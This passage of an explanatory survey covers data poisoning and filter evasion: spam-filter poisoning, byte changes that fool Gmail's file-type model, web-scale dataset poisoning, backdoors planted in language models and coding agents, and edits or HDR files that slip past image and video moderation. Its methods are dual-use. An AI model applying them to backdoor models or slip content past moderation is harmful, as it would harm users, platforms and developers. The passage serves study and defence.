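The simulation covered only the core formula, not X's other protections, such as detecting groups that rate together. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since deployed countermeasures. Even so, a cap on ratings per account would do little against this attack, because each account needs to rate the target note only once.

Chatbots that learn from users' approval have a related weakness. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attacker who prompts a language model so that it sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants, then rewards that answer through the ordinary feedback buttons. A few hundred such examples measurably changed the model's answers to other people, even when mixed with honest feedback.

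### Checks before a retrained filter goes live

Bursztein's first safeguard against "not spam" campaigns is to cap the number of reports that count from each account, or to give each further report less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, an account's total influence stays below that of two full reports, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Spammers can get around either limit by using many accounts, and compromised accounts may be harder to spot than fake ones because real people opened them.

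The provider can also compare the new model with the previous one before release. It might run both on the same incoming mail while acting only on the old model's output, test both on past mail, or try the new one on a small share of traffic. If the new model would deliver a large group of messages that the old one blocked, someone should review them. Such differences are hard to interpret because a retrained filter is supposed to behave differently as spam changes. An attacker who shifts the filter slightly at each update might also avoid triggering an alarm.

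A trusted test set, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, has labels that don't depend on user reports, so false reports can't corrupt them. Staff collect known attacks and normal messages, and the provider releases a new model only if it classifies them correctly. The test can reveal damage to the filter only if it affects the kinds of mail in the set.

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tried to get past safeguards like these in its own product. Kaspersky targeted a neural network that reads the technical headers of emails and holds suspicious ones back for a second scan. The network learns from the verdicts of the company's other spam filters. The imagined attacker wanted it to hold back all mail from a rival company, so they sent obvious spam with headers imitating that rival's. The other filters correctly labelled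 these messages as spam, as SpamBayes users had done with the dictionary emails.

Once poisoned messages made up more than 5% of the training data, the model strongly tended to hold back the company's real mail, but the usual accuracy measures barely changed. One reason is that the test data contained the same share of poisoned messages with the same labels, so treating the company's headers as a sign of spam was scored as correct. A trusted test set would have shown the damage, but only if it included enough mail from that company.

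With 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million to reach 5%, which Kaspersky's researchers thought their monitoring would probably notice. They then added a backdoor, a date in the header that matched the day of the new model's release, and 0.1%, or 100,000 messages, was enough. When they set the date a year ahead, none of their tests found anything, because the model behaved normally until then.

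Standard statistical comparisons of the old and new models also helped little. With a large sample, they flagged a difference even between two models trained on clean data, and with a small one they often missed the attack. The researchers had more success when they measured how far the whole distribution of scores for legitimate mail had moved and compared this with the usual movement between clean versions. This method detected every attack except the delayed one. The experiment tested a company's own product and was run by people who knew how it worked, so it gives little indication of how often outsiders would succeed, but it does show that a filter can pass its release tests and still be poisoned.

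### A few bytes that misled Gmail's file-type model

Spammers also evade Gmail's filters without touching the training data, sometimes by very simple methods. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put a list of reputable web domains in an earlier, hidden attachment, hoping the classifier would treat the email as legitimate.

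Optimisation was useful against a different part of Gmail. Running every malware detector on every attachment would take too long, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then identifies the file type to choose a suitable scanner. One of the models that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may never reach the scanner that specialises in PDFs.

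Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail was using the same version, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues could calculate which bytes most influenced its answer (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). They tested 1,130 files of 113 types, and changing five bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90% of them. Some of these changes would have broken the file, so they repeated the attack on seven common formats and altered only parts that can change harmlessly, such as comments. Reaching a 90% success rate then took 13 bytes.

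This rate is only for fooling Magika. Getting malware through Gmail is harder because Gmail also checks file extensions. It blocks files ending in .exe and apparently sends those ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner. For their full test, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed, removed its extension and altered it to fool Magika and older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The study shows that the full attack can work, but doesn't give a success rate for it.

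The researchers, who had Gmail's permission, then looked for a defence. Adversarial training did poorly. Training the model to resist changes of up to 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time. Giving Gmail a privately retrained model helped at first, cutting the success rate for 10-byte changes to 35%. But attackers could regain most of their lost success rate by training several surrogate models and finding changes that fooled all of them.

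The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round is weak encryption, but it leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn from and adds less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

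The improvement from 13 bytes for a 90% success rate to 50 bytes for 20% is partly because the first figure assumes the attacker has full access to the model and the second does not. An attacker who obtained the key, or could test a very large number of files against Gmail, would succeed more than 20% of the time. The defence's inventors also ran the tests, though two of them, Nasr and Carlini, have spent years breaking other people's defences and are less likely than most to have tested their own too leniently.

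Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues admit that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody looks at an attachment's bytes, so a criminal could change 1,000 of them as long as the malware still runs. They count changed bytes anyway because this makes defences easier to compare. The search for small changes was still useful for Gmail, because it exposed a weakness in a live system and Google replaced the vulnerable model.

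## Poisoned training data collected from the open web

Gmail's attackers needed accounts, and a provider can limit what each account contributes, but data collected from the open web has no such limit. Companies and researchers gather training data with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Crawlers collect far too much for people to read. Anyone who owns a website, or can edit or comment on somebody else's, may supply training examples to image classifiers, search engines and chatbots.

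Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could be sure of getting them there.

### Pictures that change after a dataset lists them

Large image datasets often list the web addresses of pictures instead of including the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, gives addresses and captions for about 400 million pictures, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites. A picture can therefore change after it is listed but before somebody downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

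An attacker can change a site's pictures without breaking into it. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and serve new pictures from the old addresses. In 2022, 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues ranked the domains for sale by price per picture and estimated that control of at least 0.01% of each of ten datasets would cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

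To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them. They found only one domain with both a new owner and new pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

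### Wikipedia edits timed just before a snapshot

The other route requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so people who want its text for training use the snapshots it publishes. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures a false edit before they revert it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

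The snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. The researchers could usually predict from earlier snapshots when it would reach each article, to within about 30 minutes. They combined this with records of how long past reversions had taken, and estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this. Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would lower the figure. Among the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to learn from.

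### Hashes and delays

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, so that a download program can discard any file that no longer matches. This completely stops attackers from substituting pictures, but it also discards pictures that a site has only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The check would discard more than 60% of the pictures still available, almost all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash would keep the resized copies, but attackers can alter a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

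For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that trusted editors' corrections can be added. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%.

By 2024, six of the ten datasets had published hashes, including LAION-400M, and the most popular download tool had an option to check them. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to its snapshots. Neither defence helps much with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many language models. Its pages have no trusted original to compare with and no editors who would notice a malicious change.

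### How few image-caption pairs are enough

Much image labelling and search relies on models like CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture x into an embedding f(x), and the other turns a text into an embedding g(text). Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To label a new photograph, the program compares it with a description of each possible category:

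label = the category t for which f(x) · g("a photo of a t") is largest

An image search engine can use the same dot product to rank pictures for a typed query.

An attacker who wants CLIP to label one photograph "basketball" can add copies of it to the training data with captions about basketball. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used several different captions, because with only one, training might move the caption's embedding towards the photograph's instead of moving the photograph's towards the caption's. They put three such image-caption pairs into a dataset of 3 million. Of the models trained this way, 40% gave the photograph the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels. With 15 pairs in 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

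A backdoor takes more examples because it has to work on pictures the attacker hasn't chosen in advance. Carlini and Terzis added a small checkerboard patch to 300 of the 3 million pictures and gave those 300 captions about the target category. The trained model then gave pictures with the patch the attacker's label about half the time. Pairs of pictures with the patch also had an embedding similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. In a search engine built on such a model, pictures with the patch would probably appear as close matches for one another, whatever they showed.

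The buyer of an expired domain can't write the captions, as these attackers could, so Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions that already suited the attack and whose pictures were on domains costing no more than $1,000 in total. They swapped the pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. The same number of poisoned pictures made Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which is meant to catch sexual images, flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. An attacker could use this method to make a moderation system block a picture that the attacker can't edit.

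The poisoned pictures don't have to resemble the originals, so a limit on pixel changes is of little use to a defender. Dataset makers remove exact duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis note that adding a little random noise to each copy is enough to get past that check. Later defences look for poisoned examples in other ways. For instance, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) explores three measures of whether a picture is an outlier in the training data.

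### The study of 250 documents

Language models learn from much larger collections, which might protect them if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because the number of documents to plant would grow with the collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

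They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

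The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in all the models. The effect was about the same across models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

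Earlier work assumed that an attacker could control 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in this study. If 250 documents are enough, one person could carry out the attack, and it gets easier as companies crawl more of the web, because there are more places to plant the same few documents. One likely reason that more clean text doesn't raise the number needed is that it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Larger models also learn more from each example.

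The pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 runs that tried to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever their share of the data. The count therefore seems to matter more than the percentage, but the count needed depends on the attacker's goal, and the figure of 250 applies only to making a model produce gibberish.

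The study has other limits. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and commercial models can be much larger than 13 billion parameters. Companies also put their models through post-training, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. Continued training on clean text did weaken a similar backdoor. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, recommended in Fortune (2025) that companies also check their sources more carefully and filter more aggressively. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker has to get them past the crawler and the filters.

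### From a web comment to a finished model

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would make it that far. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their copies of these pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts the text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance for a random page is then

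0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, though, so about 6,300 comments would do if the attacker could skip them. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers didn't post on live sites and so didn't face their spam filters. Advertisements failed as a route, since their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

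Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study but preserved about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose. Gibberish attacks are easy to measure in the laboratory, but they may therefore be among the easier attacks to stop.

Even when poisoned claims reach the model, their effect may fade with further training. The researchers trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training on clean examples, the gap shrank to less than 3 percentage points. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

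Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents, written like technical notes, stated that a file path containing the word "anthropic" called for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's site. After clean post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests containing such a path. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter model. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal anything wrong with the models.

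The two results may differ because a preference between car makers competes with everything else the model reads about cars, whereas hardly any clean text contradicts an invented rule about file paths. The second attack also used around 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training data, which is far more than 250. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the model issued the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 0% without the trigger. That rate is too low to make the attack dependable. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to grow with model size and think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical than finding every poisoned document.

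### Nightshade and the artists' case for poisoning

Some people poison data to protect their own work. Many artists object to companies training image generators on their pictures without permission, and *Nightshade* (2023) offers them a tool for damaging generators trained this way. The tool alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that a person still sees a dog but a generator learns features of some other object. If a generator trains on enough such pictures captioned "dog", it begins to draw the wrong thing when users ask for a dog. The attack targets one kind of request at a time, since even an enormous dataset contains relatively few pictures for most words.

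The research on small, computed changes fits this case well because an artist wants visitors to see the picture as it was painted, and so has to limit visible changes.

The paper's stated hope is that such tools will encourage companies and owners to negotiate licences for training data. The usual roles are reversed here, because the "attacker" is the owner whose property was taken, and a tool that cleans the data may help a company ignore the owner's wishes. But the altered pictures affect anyone who trains on them, including people with no part in the dispute.

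Artists are at a technical disadvantage, however. Souly and colleagues point out that a poisoner has to choose the examples first, while the defender can inspect them afterwards and adapt. An artist can't update a picture that a company has already downloaded, but the company can try each new cleaning method on it. LightShed, a method academic researchers presented in 2025, learns from examples what Nightshade's changes look like, then detects and removes them in other pictures. Nightshade might still raise the cost of using art without permission, but it offers no lasting protection for a picture already online.

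### Campaigns against AI training in 2026

Poison Fountain, a campaign against AI models in general, started in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people are involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies, and that the idea came largely from the 250-document study.

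That study gives the campaign less support than its organisers seem to think. The poisoned models in it wrote gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise worked normally, whereas faulty code without a trigger is meant to make a model worse across the board. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in small language models and found that it roughly follows

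Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are positive constants for a given model and stage of training. Here the percentage does matter. If a company doubles its clean data while the campaign's output stays the same, ε falls by about half and the damage shrinks. The campaign might do better on a narrow subject, such as a little-used programming library, where a few hundred bad pages could be a large part of what the model reads.

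*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines whether the faulty code gets into training data at all. It follows the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, which feed crawlers endless generated pages, through crawling and filtering. According to the paper, nobody had previously measured the output of such tools in use, and an effect on a model is possible but not established.

Other campaigners write false posts by hand. A Reddit group called r/poison, also founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success seems to be getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state once that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search assistant reads current web pages when it answers, so it can repeat a false post without having trained on it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes an invented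 article that chatbots were repeating within 24 hours. They probably also read it on the web while answering, because 24 hours is much too short for a company to train and release a new model.

There seems to be no public evidence so far that any of these campaigns has changed a deployed model through its training data. This is only weak evidence against hidden backdoors, because companies rarely publish what they train on. Poison Fountain has a different aim, and if it had made a major model noticeably worse at programming, the company's ordinary tests and programmers' complaints would probably have shown it.

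## Advertising images altered to pass image filters

The evidence that advertisers get past image filters is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has poisoned a deployed model through the web. In 2018, sellers of pornographic apps and videos advertised on two Chinese sites that forbid explicit pictures, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblog Sina Weibo. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes these advertisements. The advertisers put contact details in each picture, such as a messaging name or a QR code, and altered the pictures so that filters would miss the nudity.

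### How the researchers found the advertisements

Ordinary filters are poorly suited to finding images that have already passed them, so Yuan and colleagues relied on two features that advertisers can't easily remove. Buyers need the contact details, and part of the image has to stay visibly sexual to attract attention.

Their detector therefore first looks for contact details by searching each picture for text or a QR code, and ignores the picture if it finds neither. All 250 advertisements the researchers collected by hand contained contact details, so this step should miss few advertisements. A second network then outlines each person in the picture. The program crops the picture to each person and gives the crop and the outline to a classifier trained on 85,000 pornographic pictures and about 100,000 others, including many of athletes. Noise or patterns in the background then matter much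 less, and an advertiser has to disguise every naked person in the picture instead of just one.

On 500 hand-labelled pictures, half of them advertisements of this kind, the detector found 85% of the advertisements, and 91% of the pictures it flagged were such advertisements. In 26 of the 38 advertisements it missed, it had failed to detect the text.

The researchers ran the detector on 4.04 million pictures from the two sites. Finally, it sent each suspicious picture to four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and the AI company Clarifai, and kept only those that at least one of them missed. This left 4,353 pictures, about one in 930. Of these, 35.6% passed all four filters. The best filter, Yahoo's, caught 39.7%.

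A site running all four filters together would still have let through about 1,550 of these advertisements. This doesn't mean that the filters missed a third of all pornography, because the 4,353 exclude every picture that all four filters caught and any that the sites had blocked before the researchers could collect it.

The advertisers also didn't need a picture to stay up for long. They posted one picture 4,171 times from 251 accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, so its other defences did eventually work. On Weibo, 399 of the 472 accounts were still active. The problem may have been worse in China than elsewhere. In a smaller check of 80,000 pictures on Twitter, the researchers found only six such advertisements, and they attributed the difference to China's stricter rules on explicit content.

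### Why visible edits were enough

The advertisers most often added random noise, which they did to 48.9% of the pictures. They covered parts of the body in 34.8%, rotated 24.9%, blurred 19.0% and changed the colours of 3.7%. Nearly a fifth of the pictures combined three or more kinds of edit.

Noise and blur work because the first layer of a typical image classifier responds to edges, the places where brightness or colour changes sharply. Noise adds many false edges and blur weakens the real ones. Yuan and colleagues found that the advertisers' edits had badly degraded the output of the first layer of Yahoo's model. Later layers build on that output, so they receive less useful information about the image.

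Loss of colour works for a different reason. When the researchers tinted ordinary pornographic pictures, Google's and Yahoo's filters recognised red versions most easily and green ones least, which suggests that both filters relied partly on skin colour. Turning a picture by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, but tilting it halfway between made it harder to detect, possibly because few of the filters' training pictures were tilted.

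People can easily recognize what these altered images show, even when a picture of a naked body is grainy and green, and buyers don't mind the editing. So the advertisers had no reason to stay within a perturbation budget.

Yuan and colleagues also searched the pictures they had found for any that looked unaltered but passed every filter, as an optimised adversarial example might. They found none. To check that their detector wasn't missing such pictures, they made 200 with a standard optimisation attack on Yahoo's model, and the detector caught 196. It might still have missed pictures that somebody had optimised against a similar detector. But the advertisers seem to have wanted easy edits they could apply in bulk. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were altered versions of the same one.

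### Three commercial filters in 2026

Image models have improved a lot since 2018, so these edits might no longer work. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested this on the moderation services that OpenAI, Amazon and Google offer to other companies. They applied seven simple edits, including blur, noise, greyscale and colour inversion, which turns a picture into its negative. None of the edits relied on knowledge of the filters. The study took about 600,000 queries.

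The attack success rate here is the share of the pictures a service had originally flagged that passed after the edit. The comparison of the three services used 1,000 pornographic pictures:

| Service | Flagged before editing | Greyscale | Colour channels swapped | Colours inverted | Black and white specks (similarity at least 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 1.77% | 3.12% | 43.97% | 45.53% |
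| Google | 985 | 1.12% | 0.81% | 6.29% | 31.68% |
| OpenAI | 912 | 4.17% | 1.32% | 8.11% | 30.37% |

Converting pictures to greyscale now does very little, so these services probably depend less on skin colour than the filters of 2018 did. Inversion still gets 423 of the 962 flagged pictures past Amazon's service. The study doesn't establish why Amazon's service does so much worse than the other two. OpenAI's service missed 88 pictures without any editing, and inversion adds 74 misses, so an advertiser would gain less from inverting a picture than from choosing one that the service already misses.

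Inverting a picture's colors changes its pixels far more than ordinary robustness tests allow. A black pixel becomes white, a change of 255 levels where the typical limit is 8, but people can still tell what the picture shows.

Enough noise or blur will destroy a picture. To exclude such cases, Alecci and colleagues used a similarity score that compares the structure of two pictures at several levels of detail and equals 1 if they are identical. For each picture, they chose the strongest version of an edit that kept the score at or above a threshold. The success rates rose as they lowered the threshold. The last column of the table shows the results for one kind of noise at a threshold of 0.6. With no threshold, another kind of noise eventually got every flagged picture past OpenAI's service, but this result means little because some of those pictures may no longer have shown anything recognisable.

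This threshold suits advertisers better than a pixel budget because it allows noise that people can see. But it doesn't measure whether the picture would attract a buyer. A picture might attract one despite scoring below 0.6, or fail to despite scoring above it.

The researchers tested other kinds of harmful content only on OpenAI's service, which is free. Before editing, the service flagged 704 pictures of sexual content, violence and self-harm from a collection called UnsafeBench. Inversion got 34.66% of these past the service, about four times the rate for the pornographic pictures. Averaged over all the edits, self-harm was the easiest category to get past the service, followed by sexual content, and violence was the hardest at most thresholds. The service also flagged 1,337 pictures from a collection of memes, many of which depend on text inside the picture, and inversion got 21.47%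 of those through.

These differences may have arisen because the service's confidence scores for many of the UnsafeBench pictures were barely high enough to flag them, so a small drop let them through. If so, a company that tests its filter only on blatant pornography will overestimate how well the filter handles self-harm.

These tests examined the services on their own. A platform that uses one may also have user reports, human reviewers and account bans, so its users wouldn't necessarily see 44% of inverted pictures. Alecci and colleagues similarly conclude that companies should use these services as one layer among several.

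### Files that show the filter a different picture

In all these cases, the filter and the viewer receive the same altered picture, but only the filter misreads it. An advertiser can also make a file that displays one picture to the filter and another to the viewer. Yuan and colleagues found one in 2018 that showed different content on white and black backgrounds, so it looked different in Firefox and Chrome.

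*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more convincing version that uses high-dynamic-range photographs, which have a wider range of brightness than ordinary ones and which many phones can now display. Such a file contains an ordinary picture, called the base, and a gain map, which specifies how much a newer screen should brighten or darken each part of the base. Older software that doesn't support gain maps shows only the base.

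The two versions are supposed to show the same scene, but the file format doesn't enforce this. A gain map can hold adjustments so large that they turn the base into an unrelated picture. The filter then processes a harmless photograph, while a viewer with a suitable screen sees pornography.

The researchers chose 100 sexual pictures that six commercial moderation services all flagged when sent directly. They hid each picture in a file with a harmless base. None of the six services flagged any of the files, and neither did nine vision-language models (language models that can also process pictures). Ten people compared 20 of the reconstructed pictures with the originals on their own devices and noticed no difference.

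The fault is in the pipeline, the steps that decode a file and pass it to the classifier. The classifiers correctly labelled the pictures they received. A more accurate classifier, or one perfectly robust to small changes, would have given the same labels.

The attack works only if the platform keeps the gain map and the viewer has a suitable screen. At least one large platform apparently keeps the map, because it confirmed the weakness, rated it as high severity and paid the researchers a reward. The researchers kept their test posts private or shared them only between their own accounts. The study reports no case of an advertiser using the method.

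The same files can deceive people who give tasks to AI agents. In one set of tests, the user saw the correct details in a picture, such as the address to send an email to, while the agent read different ones from the base. The attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of five agents. In another set, the user asked the agents to publish only suitable pictures, and four of them published nearly every harmful one. The fifth, from DeepSeek, resisted 82 of 120 attacks by examining the files more closely. It took an average of 7.8 minutes per task, compared with about one minute for the others.

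### Video frames that the filter never reads

Video filters had a similar problem years earlier. Examining every frame takes a lot of computation, so programs usually sample a few. *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) showed that Google's video-labelling service, tested in April 2017, read only the first frame of each second. When the researchers replaced those frames in a video of animals with a picture of a car, the service labelled the video as an Audi with 98% confidence. At 25 frames per second, they had changed 4% of the frames, and viewers would still have understood the original video.

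The researchers also tried videos made of optimised adversarial examples, but these did not fool the service. They thought video compression was likely to remove such small changes. The attack that worked depended on knowing which frames the service read, which they could learn by uploading a few test videos.

As a remedy, they proposed sampling frames at random. An attacker who replaces one frame in 25 will then control only about 4% of the sample. They checked this by replacing two frames at random positions in each second, and the service's labels stayed mostly the same.

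Random sampling is less effective against someone who inserts a short harmful clip into a long harmless video. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) inserted four-second clips of violence, crime or pornography at random points and asked five open models whether the video contained them. A model that reads 16 frames from a two-minute video leaves gaps of about eight seconds, so the whole clip can fall between two frames. On average, the models missed 99% of the violent clips, 91% of the crime clips and 100% of the pornographic clips.

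The gaps can't explain all of this. With a frame every eight seconds, a four-second clip placed at random should still be sampled about half the time, so the models must have overlooked many clips that they did sample. The researchers confirmed this by showing the harmful clip in a corner of every frame, or as a transparent layer over the whole video, and the models still missed most of it. In one model, the part that converts frames into numbers could recognise the harmful content much better than the full model could, so later steps must have lost the information. These were small models, and current ones may do better, but sampling more frames wouldn't fix this part of the problem.

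### What better training and decoding would fix

Platforms could stop the high-dynamic-range attack fairly easily. They could remove the gain map from every upload, which would make photographs duller, or run the filter on both versions of each picture. The second option takes more computing time but should catch pornography in either version.

But each version may follow the rules on its own, as when an agent reads a different email address from the one its user sees. To catch such cases, Shen and colleagues built a check that compares the structure and colours of the two versions. It flagged all 600 altered files in their test and one of 134 genuine photographs from eight phone models. At that rate, a platform that receives a million such photographs a day would get about 7,500 false alarms. A single false alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, however. The researchers also tried to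 get small text changes past their own check and succeeded in one of 100 cases.

Each fix of this kind deals with one difference between the image the filter checks and the image the viewer sees. Earlier attacks used transparency, or the way software shrinks a large picture before a classifier processes it. A platform could avoid all such attacks by filtering exactly what its users see, but users have different screens and browsers, so it may have to check several versions.

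A filter that reads more frames of a video can still miss harmful content. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked an AI video generator for harmful actions that unfold in steps. They checked the results with a filter they had built to resemble commercial ones. It read 8 of each video's 97 frames and blocked the video if any of the 8 looked unsafe. With four attempts per request, 32.7% of the requests produced a harmful video that passed. Reading all 97 frames would have caught about a third of these videos. The rest would still have passed, because the filter classified every frame as safe.

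More frames can't help with those, because the filter's score for a video is

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉₇)

where each s is the score of one frame. The maximum is the same in any order, so the filter has to treat a video and a shuffled copy of it alike. People don't. The 110 participants in the study would have blocked 70.6% of the videos that passed but only 16.0% of the shuffled copies. A detector that took the order into account could tell the two apart, but not very well. Given one of each, it would rate the real video as more harmful about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers didn't test any live service, so it isn't known how many harmful videos get through in this way.

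The obvious remedy for noise, blur and inverted colours is to train filters on pictures with these edits. Another is to clean up each picture before the filter processes it, but this works unevenly. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) smoothed pornographic pictures that contained black and white specks. This lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8% on Amazon's filter but left it at 100% on Google's and Microsoft's. When the pictures contained a different kind of noise, smoothing raised the success rate on Alibaba's filter from 3% to 42%. The samples were small, with fewer than 100 pictures per filter, but smoothing that helps against one edit can evidently make another more effective. They also suggested retraining the filters on altered pictures, but couldn't try this because the filters belonged to other companies.

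A test from April 2026 gives some idea of what retraining might do. For *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,700 pictures, 1,100 of them from online communities that try to evade moderation. The pictures contain harmful text that people can read but models often can't, because it is tiny, partly covered or formed by the shapes in a landscape. The researchers trained an open model on half of the pictures and an equal number of harmless ones, then tested it on the rest. The share of harmful pictures that it passed as safe fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, while the share of harmless pictures that it flagged rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

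However, the retrained model could read the hidden text in only 34.9% of the pictures, up from 24.8%, so it was evidently flagging many pictures whose text it couldn't read. The researchers suspect that it had mostly learned what such pictures look like. If they are right, it would also flag innocent messages in the same styles and miss harmful ones in a new style.

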